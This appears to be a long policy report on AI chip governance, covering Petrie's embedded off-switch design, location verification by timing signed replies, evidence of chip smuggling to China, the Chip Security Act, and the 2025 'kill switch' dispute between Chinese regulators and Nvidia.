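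As a rough guide, the two suggested that a cost increase of 1% or 2% would be acceptable in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required the hardware, and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported it. For a $10 billion data centre, that would be $100 million to $2 billion. They had reason to think the guarantee processor would be cheap compared with the AI chip. The enclosure was harder to price because nobody had published a finished design that combined the cooling, the sensors and the self-destruct system.

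### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025), Petrie proposed a simpler device that might be harder to remove. His 2024 firmware licence had relied on a few security components, and an attacker who disabled one of them might unlock the whole chip. The new design puts thousands of independent "security blocks" among the chip's ordinary circuits. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits.

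Each block performs some small but essential task. It might add numbers, or send packets of data left or right according to the first digit of their address. The block works only while it has permission:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, so it does not perform its task.
2. It generates a random 128-bit number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to the authority that approves use.
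3. The authority signs the number with its private key. The signed number is a licence for that block alone.
4. The block checks the signature using a public key built into its circuits and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops again.

An owner could reuse an old licence only if a block generated the same random number again. Petrie estimated the chance of that at about 10^-25, even over five years of twice-daily licences for a million chips. In this main version, the chip also contains no secret for an attacker to extract.

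The blocks would take up little room. A published circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, which puts a whole block at roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Communication would be a larger task, because if each block needs its own licence twice a day, an authority responsible for a million chips would have to sign 20 billion licences daily.

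Petrie considered an attacker with a secret budget of $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which allows an average of at most $100,000 per chip. The attacker could try to cause errors with lasers or sudden changes in voltage, but would have to do so in thousands of places. Cutting and rewiring the circuits would take thousands of precise edits, and the features on modern AI chips are smaller than most common editing tools can resolve. Petrie also proposed putting the licence circuits beside the essential ones, so that an edit to one might break the other.

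Copying the same block thousands of times does not protect against a flaw in its logic, because an attack that exploits the flaw would work on every copy. Petrie therefore recommended mixing several kinds of block, including some that use cryptography a quantum computer could not break and others that use a permanent counter instead of random numbers.

One version uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and every monthly licence reveals 50 of them. Petrie estimates that an attacker who had collected five years of licences would know at most about half the bits and would need about 2^25 guesses to forge another licence. With a one-second delay after each attempt, that would take about a year. This design is weaker than a block that checks signatures, but a breakthrough in code-breaking would not affect it.

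The chip's designers would also have to make sure that every useful route through the chip passed through several blocks. If they missed a route, an owner could write software that used only the unguarded parts.

Petrie estimated the size of the blocks from published circuits and assessed the attacks by argument. He did not report building or testing the design. A test chip would show whether the blocks slow down ordinary work and how often a faulty block disables an otherwise good chip. It would also show how long a well-equipped laboratory needs to get past the blocks, which matters most to the case for the design.

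Thousands of blocks don't protect against theft of the authority's private key, a weakness the off-switch shares with the firmware licence. If every copy of the key were destroyed, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie proposed requiring several signatures, as he had in 2024, along with secure backups and different keys for different batches of chips.

Unlike a flexHEG, the off-switch cannot determine what a chip is doing, so it cannot count the FLOP in a training run or prove anything about a model. The authority has to use other evidence to decide whom to license, and Petrie left open whether that authority should be a national regulator or a group of countries. Manufacturers would also have to agree to include the blocks in new designs, because nobody can add them to a finished chip.

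## The turn to export-control enforcement, 2024 to July 2025

In July 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that directed the Commerce Department to report on what could be done, in a section titled "Feasibility of On-Chip Mechanisms for Export Control", according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). A year later, both houses of Congress had bills to require location verification for exported AI chips, and the White House had endorsed exploring the idea. None of these measures would have required chips to provide evidence about training runs.

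Lawmakers took up more of researchers' work in this period, specifically the part that dealt with smuggling. Researchers had not suddenly changed their minds, since CNAS had already put export enforcement ahead of treaties in January 2024.

### Evidence of smuggling

Several smuggling cases were public by mid-2025. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. An article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

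Prosecutors in Singapore charged three people with fraud in a case about servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China over three months. At about $37,500 per chip, the price in the Russian case, that would be roughly 27,000 chips.

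These cases prove that smuggling happened, but they don't show how many chips were smuggled in total. In June 2025, Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist published an estimate based on open sources and a probabilistic model. They concluded that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips may have been smuggled into China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). A preview of the work in AI Frontiers a month earlier gave a figure of 100,000, with a range from tens of thousands to one million depending on the model's assumptions. In February 2024, CNAS researchers had warned BIS that smuggling could reach thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year by 2025.

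In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist also give general reasons to expect a lot of smuggling. They point out that China has a long history of smuggling restricted American technology, which has rarely led to penalties. American chips are also faster and more plentiful than the ones Chinese buyers can get legally, and have more mature software. These arguments make large-scale smuggling plausible, but they don't narrow the range of estimates much.

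The range matters less for judging whether smuggled chips could support a large training run than for judging whether the export controls work. If the chips were all H100s, even 10,000 of them could complete Shavit's Chinchilla-280B run in about eleven and a half days at full speed, provided that one developer had them all in one cluster. Grunewald told Transformer that shipments vary from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. The effectiveness of the controls, however, depends heavily on how much of China's computing power comes from smuggling. Grunewald told The Economist that he estimated the share at between a tenth and a half of the country's capacity for training AI models.

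The people making these estimates also favoured tracking chips. Fist had co-written the CNAS proposal of December 2024, and IAPS had published a design for location checks. Nvidia had the opposite interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". There are documented cases of diversion, and Nvidia was poorly placed to know, since it had also said that it could not track its products after sale.

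### What BIS could not see

The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on exporters to check their customers against the Entity List, its roster of restricted organisations. CNAS explains that these checks were easy to evade because anyone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. Investigators may need years to uncover what the company is doing and add it to the list, and by then the company may no longer exist.

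Many sales also go through intermediaries. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from resellers, which get their stock from a few large distributors. There are many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips, although they must ask questions if there are warning signs. Foreign resellers are also liable under American law, but tracing the chips through their records may require help from foreign governments.

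BIS could send inspectors, but it had few resources for this, and the Malaysian case showed that a smuggler could prepare for a visit. An article in Lawfare (2025) said the agency needed secure facilities and classified workstations to sustain enforcement. In July 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The administration had by then requested $450 million for the next fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald did not expect this to close the gap.

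Fist told Reuters that the agency had no idea which exported chips to investigate first. A location check would let it separate chips that had very probably not been smuggled from those that deserved a closer look. A list of suspect chips could help an agency with few inspectors, even if many of the chips turned out not to have been smuggled.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with models that competed with leading American ones. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reports that this gave the issue of chip smuggling "new urgency". It cites the analysis firm SemiAnalysis as saying that DeepSeek had built its systems with Nvidia chips banned from sale to China.

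That does not establish that DeepSeek used smuggled chips. Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 in China until the October 2023 rule, so a Chinese company could own chips it was no longer allowed to buy. Estimates of how many chips DeepSeek had also differed. According to AI Frontiers, the company claimed to have 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, while other reports put the number at about 50,000.

American lawmakers who proposed tracking mostly concluded that DeepSeek's success had depended on smuggled chips and that the United States needed better enforcement. If DeepSeek had instead succeeded mainly by getting more out of fewer chips, tracking would help less, because a developer would need to smuggle fewer of them.

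The episode sped up a turn to enforcement that had already begun. The Senate committee had asked for its feasibility report six months earlier, and CNAS had published its proposal in December 2024.

### No treaty to verify

In early 2025, no international agreement limited the training of AI models, and Congress could not create one alone. Shavit's scheme required a rival government's consent, but the United States could set conditions on its own AI chip exports through a law or regulation.

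Domestic policy no longer gave much reason to verify training either, because Trump had revoked the executive order behind the requirement to report large training runs. His administration was also working to replace the AI Diffusion rule and needed a way to sell chips abroad without losing track of them. AI Frontiers reports that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called for a "trust but verify" approach to preventing diversion. Ronald Reagan had made that phrase famous in arms-control talks with the Soviet Union, and Sacks applied it to chip customers.

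It is hard to document how much the poor prospects for a treaty influenced lawmakers. Representative Bill Foster, who announced the first tracking plan, spoke to Reuters about smuggling and Chinese weapons, not about failed diplomacy. His remarks are direct evidence that smuggling was a motive. Any influence from the lack of a treaty has to be inferred from what Congress could and could not do.

### The CNAS working paper of December 2024

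In the CNAS working paper, Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri repeated the think tank's earlier complaint that the export controls were too broad and hard to enforce. They said the controls were broad because officials could not see who had the chips or how they were used, and so had to restrict whole categories of chips and whole countries.

Fist and his colleagues expected the controls to get broader still, because as developers needed less hardware to reach a given dangerous ability, the controls would have to cover more products to keep blocking it. Dropping the controls and monitoring how everyone used AI instead would require intrusive surveillance. They presented hardware mechanisms as a way to avoid both broader controls and surveillance.

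Proposals discussed in this period included location verification, offline licensing and "bandwidth bottlenecking", a version of the fixed set. With bandwidth bottlenecking, chips could either store a list of approved partners or count the devices on their fast network and slow down when there were too many.

Unlike BIS's example of 256 chips, bandwidth bottlenecking would let the exporter change the limits after the sale. That would help the United States keep up with new training methods that need less communication, but it would also worry customers more, because a chip they had bought could suddenly become less useful. Fist and his colleagues were more cautious about offline licensing. They said they did not advocate shutting chips down at will, and suggested that several governments and companies might have to agree before issuing a licence.

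The paper recommends looking first for mechanisms that are ready immediately, such as country-level location verification, rather than asking for all three at once. The others would first need research into stronger hardware security. CNAS wanted public bodies such as DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund this research and NIST to develop new standards.

The paper also gave an example of how conditional export licensing could work. Exporting a chip to the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam would require a licence, which BIS would normally approve if the chip could verify its location and refuse if it could not. If location checks then showed that chips were leaking to China through particular companies, BIS could punish those companies without restricting the rest of the country. Later, the department could add licences or cluster limits to make smuggled chips less valuable.

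The paper treats treaties mainly as a future use. It mentions verifying compliance with international agreements, and disabling chips used in breach of one, but its recommendations concern exports, research funding and standards.

### Timing a reply

GPS is unreliable for locating chips in data centres because its signals often do not get through the walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, cites researchers who built a GPS spoofing device for about $200. The paper instead proposes measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal can travel faster than light.

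Suppose a company in Malaysia has bought an H100, and a trusted server, or "landmark", stands in Singapore. The check would go like this:

1. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The machine's main processor receives the message and passes it to the H100, since a GPU generally can't handle the network connection itself.
3. The H100 signs the number with its secret key, and the main processor sends the signed reply back.
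4. The server stops the clock, checks the signature, and works out how far away the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum distance.

Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. A signal through fibre takes 19 milliseconds each way, so a chip in Shanghai can't reply in under about 38 milliseconds. If the H100 replies in 6 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres from the server in Singapore, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in China.

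A reply in 37 milliseconds would rule out Shanghai but not the whole country. The southern tip of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the server would need a reply in under about 20 milliseconds to rule out all of China. The reply time also includes the time the chip spends signing, which the server can't distinguish from travel time. The server could safely subtract an allowance for signing only if the chip could never sign faster than that allowance.

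Brass and Aarne tried the calculation on average network times measured between data centres, rather than on replies from AI chips. Their example was a chip sold to a company in Tokyo, with the nearest landmark in Osaka. The one-way time between the two cities was 4.665 milliseconds, which gives a maximum distance of 933 kilometres, too short to reach China. From Shanghai, the one-way time to Osaka was 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a maximum of 4,848 kilometres, a radius that covers all of Japan and much of China.

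### What a reply proves

As the Osaka example shows, a fast reply proves that the chip, or at least its key, is nearby, but a slow reply proves very little. The chip's owner can always add delay but cannot reduce it below the time light needs, and even an honest message may take a long route or wait in a queue. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which proposes a related method, calls timing "one-sided evidence" for this reason.

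Ordinary internet traffic can be very slow. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, roughly the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. Under the formula, 356 milliseconds allows a distance of up to 35,600 kilometres. Because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, a reply that slow cannot rule out any location.

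Smugglers gain little by slowing a chip's replies if the rule requires it to answer quickly, because the chip in Shanghai would fail the test. The danger is greater if officials try to estimate a chip's location from several slow replies. IAPS cites experiments in which attackers used added delays to move a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection.

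A smuggler would gain more from making a chip look closer than it is. Dark fibre, private optical cable without the internet's congestion and detours, can cut the delay. How much this helps depends on how the server converts time into distance. An unsigned design note with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that landmarks time messages to one another to plot a curve of how far signals normally travel in a given time. About 95% of measured distances would fall within the curve. This gives smaller, more useful circles, but a smuggler with dark fibre could beat the normal speed, so the chip could be farther away than the curve indicates.

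Dark fibre would not defeat the strict formula, because light is no faster in a private cable than in a public one. To defeat it, an attacker would have to send the signal by radio or laser through air or space, at up to about 300 kilometres a millisecond. IAPS considered using that speed, which no attacker could beat, in the formula. But based on its experiments with real network times, it expected that many chips that were where they should be, perhaps more than half, would then fail the test. The chip in Tokyo would fail because its maximum distance from Osaka would rise to about 1,400 kilometres, far enough to reach Shanghai.

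This is harder near borders. Kaliningrad in Russia is about 100 kilometres from Gdansk in Poland, which adds only a millisecond to the round trip, so officials would need landmarks very close to the data centre to tell the two apart. An attacker could also take over the landmarks. One study that IAPS cites found that controlling a third of them could shift the estimated location by about 700 kilometres.

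All of this depends on the secret key staying in the chip. If someone extracted the key, a computer in Malaysia could respond in place of an H100 in Shanghai within a few milliseconds. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its physical quirks rather than by a key. They re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

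Even a perfect result would not show who is using the chip or for what, so the test would pass a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company was renting over the internet. It also can't locate a chip in a warehouse or a shipping container. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using timing as a continuous first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. IAPS thinks the timing test would work much better with a registry of where each chip should be.

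Such checks would probably have helped in the case of the 2,400 chips in Malaysia. The smuggler could have passed them while the chips were in the local data centre. After the chips left, they would have responded too slowly or not at all, and BIS would have known which reseller had supplied them.

### What researchers had shown on H100s

Transformer reports a successful demonstration of the method with H100 chips, using landmarks on Google Cloud Run, a service that rents out computing. Avellar and Grunewald describe an H100 prototype as "rudimentary". Neither account gives response times, the false-alarm rate or the result of any attempt to cheat.

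The demonstration is therefore good evidence that an existing H100 can answer signed challenges without new hardware. We can learn little from it about how well the check would work on thousands of chips in countries with poor connections, or against a well-funded smuggler. Google also tracks the location of chips in its own data centres, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, but it has no reason to falsify those locations.

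Cost estimates rose with closer study but stayed small by the industry's standards. IAPS first thought that a few dozen landmarks would be enough to keep chips out of restricted countries and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, was 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The firmware would add less than $1 million.

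### From Foster's plan to the Chip Security Act

On 5 May 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who had designed computer chips, would introduce a bill on chip exports. The bill would require the Commerce Department to write two kinds of rules within six months. One would require tracking, to make sure that chips were where their export licences allowed. The other would stop a chip from starting up if it was not properly licensed.

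The start-up block closely resembled the operating licences that CNAS, RAND and Petrie had designed in 2024. Foster acknowledged that the block would be more complex than tracking, but thought it was time to ask chipmakers how they would build it.

The location check in his plan demands much less of the hardware than the start-up block. For the location check, the chip only has to keep its key secret and sign correctly, while the server does the measuring and detects any missing signature. The start-up block has to work inside a machine that the smuggler owns, where nobody may notice if it fails. CNAS had similarly thought that chips would need much stronger protection against tampering if they were to measure their own distance from a server and slow themselves down when they could not prove they were in a permitted place.

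Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May. The Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar and the Democrats Foster and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a House version on 15 May. The bill would require export-controlled AI chips to have location verification 180 days after it became law, but would let manufacturers choose the method, whether timing or another. It did not require the start-up block.

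The table compares what the earlier designs offered with what reached Congress:

| Function | Earlier designs | CNAS, December 2024 | Foster's plan | Chip Security Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify location | An additional check | Ready to use | Required | Required |
| Stop a chip without a licence | CNAS, RAND, Petrie | Needs research | Required at start-up | Not required |
| Limit the size of a cluster | BIS, RAND | Needs research | Not included | Not required |
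| Measure or prove what a chip computed | Shavit, flexHEG | Needs research | Not included | Not required |

Remote attestation, the starting point for nearly every scheme since Shavit's, also remained, because timing is useless unless the server can identify the chip that replied. Lawmakers left out the functions that would have restricted a chip's work or revealed information about that work.

The bill provided no way to disable chips, so it could not stop a smuggled H100 already running in Shanghai. It could only help officials learn that the chip was missing and who had sold it. This would put pressure on resellers and cloud companies that wanted to stay in business, but much less on a shell company that planned to disappear after one sale. The shell company's supplier might still become more careful.

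Some critics called the 180-day deadline unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Petrie, by then at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's documents showed that the necessary key was already in its chips. One IAPS estimate suggested that a firmware update could take as little as six months, but even that would use about all the time the bill allowed, leaving almost none for setting up landmarks or testing them in each region. Nvidia had acknowledged that it could develop a system to report "limited telemetry", including a chip's location.

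In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the technology trade group TechNet and other industry bodies asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the tracking requirements. They called the requirements "burdensome" and wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. Nobody had reported a large trial, which supported their point about feasibility, but chipmakers were best able to run one.

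### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan the same month. According to Transformer, the plan called on the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced AI chips out of countries of concern. The administration thus supported the idea, but it committed only to exploring it, which was much less than the bill would have required.

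The administration had another goal that could conflict with export-control enforcement. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Transformer that the White House had begun to prioritize American chip firms' market share. It had relaxed the controls on some Nvidia chips, which would reduce demand for smuggled ones. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that location verification makes sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and he was not sure it would for much longer.

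Supporters thought tracking could help enforce export controls and also increase exports, because BIS would be more willing to approve sales to countries with a smuggling problem. But foreign customers would have to accept chips that report to a server, and by the end of July the Chinese authorities were questioning whether they could trust Nvidia's chips.

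## The "kill switch" label and the public reaction

In July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about technologies for tracking chips and for shutting them down remotely. It said American experts had described both as mature. CNAS had judged only tracking ready for use, and the Chip Security Act did not require any way to shut chips down. But technology journalists had been writing about the two together since May, sometimes calling them a "kill switch".

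### From Wired to the gaming press

Wired's January 2024 article on CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* included Fist's comparison with seismometers, which can detect a nuclear test but cannot prevent one. The comparison fits the parts of the paper about proving what a chip has done, but not the operating licence, which can stop a chip from working. Since the paper contained both ideas, a journalist could fairly have emphasised either.

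Reuters reported in May 2025 that Foster's plan would block unlicensed chips from starting up, but it did not call this a kill switch. Several technology sites then retold the story in stronger words.

In *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China*, Zuhair put "kill switch" in the headline and wrote that the United States would be able to make chips "useless" whenever needed, although he added that this meant chips used without a proper licence. In *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*, Lilly called the block "a kill switch of sorts" and compared it to a clamp on an illegally parked car. The clamp is a better description than "kill switch" because an owner can get a clamp removed.

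The headline of PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* used the word "bricked", which means made useless. The article distinguished between tracking a chip and disabling it, and expressed doubt that the disabling could withstand workarounds. Foster's plan did not call for permanent damage, and a chip under Petrie's firmware licence would work again once the licence was renewed.

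After Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, Kellerman went further in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, imagining "an emergency self-destruct button" on every AI chip. He mentioned the bill soon afterwards and correctly described it as being about location, but a reader could easily have thought that it included the button.

### Four different things

People have used "kill switch" for features that give an outsider very different powers.

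A **location report** tells someone roughly where a chip is. In the IAPS design, the chip keeps working whatever the result.

A licence that lapses stops the chip only when its allowance runs out. The longer the chip can run after a refusal to renew, the less the licence resembles a kill switch. A chip holding four of Petrie's weekly licences could run for about a month, but one with his embedded off-switch could run for only about half a day.

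A **remote command to disable** stops a working chip as soon as the message arrives. CNAS's "bandwidth bottlenecking" came fairly close to this, because the exporter could have tightened the bandwidth limits after the sale.

A **hidden backdoor** is a secret way into a chip that its owner doesn't know about. None of the proposals included one.

| Feature | Proposals that include it | What an outsider could do |
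|---|---|---|
| Location report | IAPS, CNAS (December 2024), Foster's plan, Chip Security Act | Learn roughly where the chip is |
| Licence that lapses | CNAS (January 2024), RAND, Petrie, flexHEG with compulsory renewal | Stop the chip after a delay by refusing renewal |
| Remote command to disable | Discussed by Sastry and colleagues as a last resort | Stop the chip at once |
| Hidden backdoor | None | Get into the chip without the owner's knowledge |

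Foster's start-up block could belong in more than one row, because engineers could have built it as a licence stored on the chip or as a request to a server each time the chip started. Foster wanted to discuss the method with chipmakers. Shavit's activity logs and BIS's fixed set involved none of the four.

### The summons

The Chinese dispute was over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China after the United States tightened its export controls in late 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed an effective ban on selling it there.

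On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned the public that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the ministry said manufacturers could use special signals to turn on cameras and microphones or collect data. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

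Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and ordered it to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and the claim about mature technologies, which it attributed to unnamed "experts in the US AI field". It did not present any technical findings about the H20.

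A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the largest fine Geopolitechs lists for the possible violations is 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much bigger threat. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. Other Chinese companies became wary of Micron. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators thought the regulator could extend its questions to other American chips.

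*Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, connected the summons to Cotton's bill and to Foster's remark that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips. But Foster was talking about tracking. The independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed with him about that, and Reuters did not report that anyone considered remote shutdown ready.

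It is unclear whether American think-tank papers were behind the regulator's claim. CNAS's January 2024 paper is a plausible source because it said that commercial chips already had much of the needed functionality, but neither the regulator nor CGTN named it. In *H20 Hate From Official China*, Schneider and Zhang think that American think-tank papers helped put China's security services on the defensive, but they mean papers that criticised H20 sales, not papers that proposed chip designs.

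### What Chinese state media added

In August the state-run newspaper Global Times asked Chinese specialists how someone might build a backdoor into a chip. In *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* (roughly, "Beware! There are many ways to put backdoors in chips"), Ma and Wu (2025) reported several possible methods but no evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. They also wrote that Foster wanted to "remotely" block unlicensed chips from starting, although Reuters had not used that word for the start-up block.

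One of the methods came from the threat-intelligence centre of Qi An Xin, a Chinese security company. An attacker could change the chip's start-up program so that it checked the chip's location or authorisation. If the check failed, the chip would not start or would run more slowly. This closely resembles an operating licence, but CNAS had wanted such a check to be public and part of the terms of sale, while Qi An Xin described it as something an attacker would hide. An owner who cannot examine the firmware cannot easily tell which kind of check a chip contains.

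Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said outsiders cannot quickly check Nvidia's denial about the H20, because most of the chip's design is secret and its important drivers and firmware are closed. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, added that a chipmaker could slip a backdoor into a driver update, because customers rarely inspect every update in full. Gu and colleagues had encountered the same secrecy when they studied the H100.

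On the weekend of 9-10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published an article with its own list of possible backdoors, including altered start-up firmware and circuits that would shut the chip down under certain physical conditions. It also called the H20 old and inefficient, at 0.37 trillion operations a second per watt compared with 0.5 to 1 for other advanced chips. According to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, the article ended by telling readers that they did not have to buy the chip.

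The complaints about age and efficiency suggest that security was not the only concern. Schneider and Zhang think parts of the Chinese government had different reasons for the campaign. The security services distrusted foreign technology and may have wanted Nvidia to fight the bills in Washington. Industrial officials could promote Huawei's chips or press Nvidia for lower prices, while diplomats could avoid treating the renewed sales as an American concession. Schneider and Zhang's account of these motives is informed guesswork, but it fits the range of complaints.

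The pressure on buyers is better documented. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August, from unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. This supports the chip industry's warning that suspicion could reduce its sales, but it doesn't show how much a real location check would reduce them, because the H20 had no such requirement and Beijing had other reasons to prefer Chinese chips.

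A day later, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly been placing tracking devices with some high-end chips to build cases against smugglers. Schneider and Zhang took this as a sign that China's security services had been "onto something". The report confirmed covert tracking but was not evidence of a backdoor, because a tracker that investigators add to a shipment is not part of Nvidia's design and gives nobody control over the chip.

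### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Nvidia first responded to the summons by telling the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone remote access or control (Fortune, 2025). It published a longer statement, *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware*, on 5 August and a Chinese version the next day, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025).

Nvidia argued that good security uses several layers of protection, so that one failure cannot compromise a whole system. It called a built-in control "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who captured it could use it against every chip that had it. Nvidia said that companies had always fixed the flaws researchers found, such as Spectre and Meltdown in ordinary processors, and cited the Clipper chip as proof of what happens when a government asks for a flaw instead.

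Nvidia also distinguished between software that a phone owner can choose to turn on, such as a feature that finds or wipes a lost phone, and a switch wired into a chip, which the chip's owner could not remove. It compared a chip with such a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake after the sale.

This is a strong argument against operating licences. A company that depends on renewals can lose its chips' computing power because of an attack on the licensing system, a political decision or an administrative failure. The comparison with a car dealer is also fair, since a chip's owner would know about a published licence scheme but have no real choice about accepting it.

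Nvidia's chips already have a single point of failure, the company's firmware signing key, although a malicious update would take effect only if owners installed it. Nvidia's 2021 limit on Ether mining was also meant to be outside the user's control. It was not a kill switch, because Nvidia had announced it and it affected only one kind of work.

Nvidia listed medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the machines that use its processors. Most of the proposals concerned data-centre AI chips and would not have affected such equipment. The hospital example from Sastry and colleagues supports the concern better, because the AI service could be running in a data centre.

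### Can a location check be a backdoor?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replied that the bill would not give anyone a way to disable a chip. In *The Chip Security Act*, the fund said that software for timing a chip's replies could not read the owner's data or change the chip's performance. A chip moved to another country would keep working as before. The exporting company would hold the location data and notify the government only if it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Transformer also concluded that neither the timing method nor the bill needed a kill switch or a backdoor.

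The IAPS design supports the main point, because an attacker who took over its timing servers could not use them to stop a chip. The attacker could make a correctly located chip look misplaced or a smuggled one look correctly located, and might learn where a company's data centres were. Any harm to an honest owner would come from how officials responded, for example by refusing its next export licence.

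The fund said the owner would control the software. The check can still help detect smuggling because it does not depend on the owner's cooperation. If a smuggler turns the software off, the chip stops responding, which is itself a reason to investigate.

The fund overstated some of its other claims. It quoted Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but left out the word "optional" at the start of Nvidia's sentence. The bill would make verification compulsory, so Nvidia's distinction does not clearly apply to it.

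The fund also said that timing could locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). That would require a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it, so almost every data centre would need a server very close by.

The main weakness in the fund's reply is that it described only what the first version of the software would do, when a foreign buyer also has to worry about later updates. Taipei Times (2025) reported that on 5 August, the day of Nvidia's long statement, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that officials were discussing "software or physical changes" to chips for better tracking. Publishing the software and letting customers inspect each update would help, but only if they could also refuse an update without losing access to their chips.

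Nvidia had distinguished between optional and compulsory controls, but it has since made one of its own optional tools compulsory for some customers. In December 2025 it confirmed that it was developing location software that customers could choose to install, TRT World reported. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia later required some overseas cloud companies to use the tool. The software still cannot be called a hidden backdoor, because those companies know about it.

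Evidence of what the wider public thought is limited. The documented reactions come from journalists, officials, companies, campaigners and some readers who chose to comment. The security specialist Schneier (2025) posted the regulator's accusation on his blog in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, and the first commenter asked whether it was technically possible. Headlines show which words people saw, but not whether they believed that AI chips had kill switches or would have objected to a location check.

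### Did the label change what lawmakers proposed?

Foster's plan of 5 May 2025 included a start-up block, but the bill of 9 May from Cotton, a member of the other party, did not. Reuters had already reported that the block was harder to build. That is a simpler explanation for the omission than a reaction to the phrase "kill switch", which had at most four days to spread between the Reuters report and the bill. The Chinese summons and Nvidia's statement came almost three months later, so they cannot explain why the original bill left out the block.

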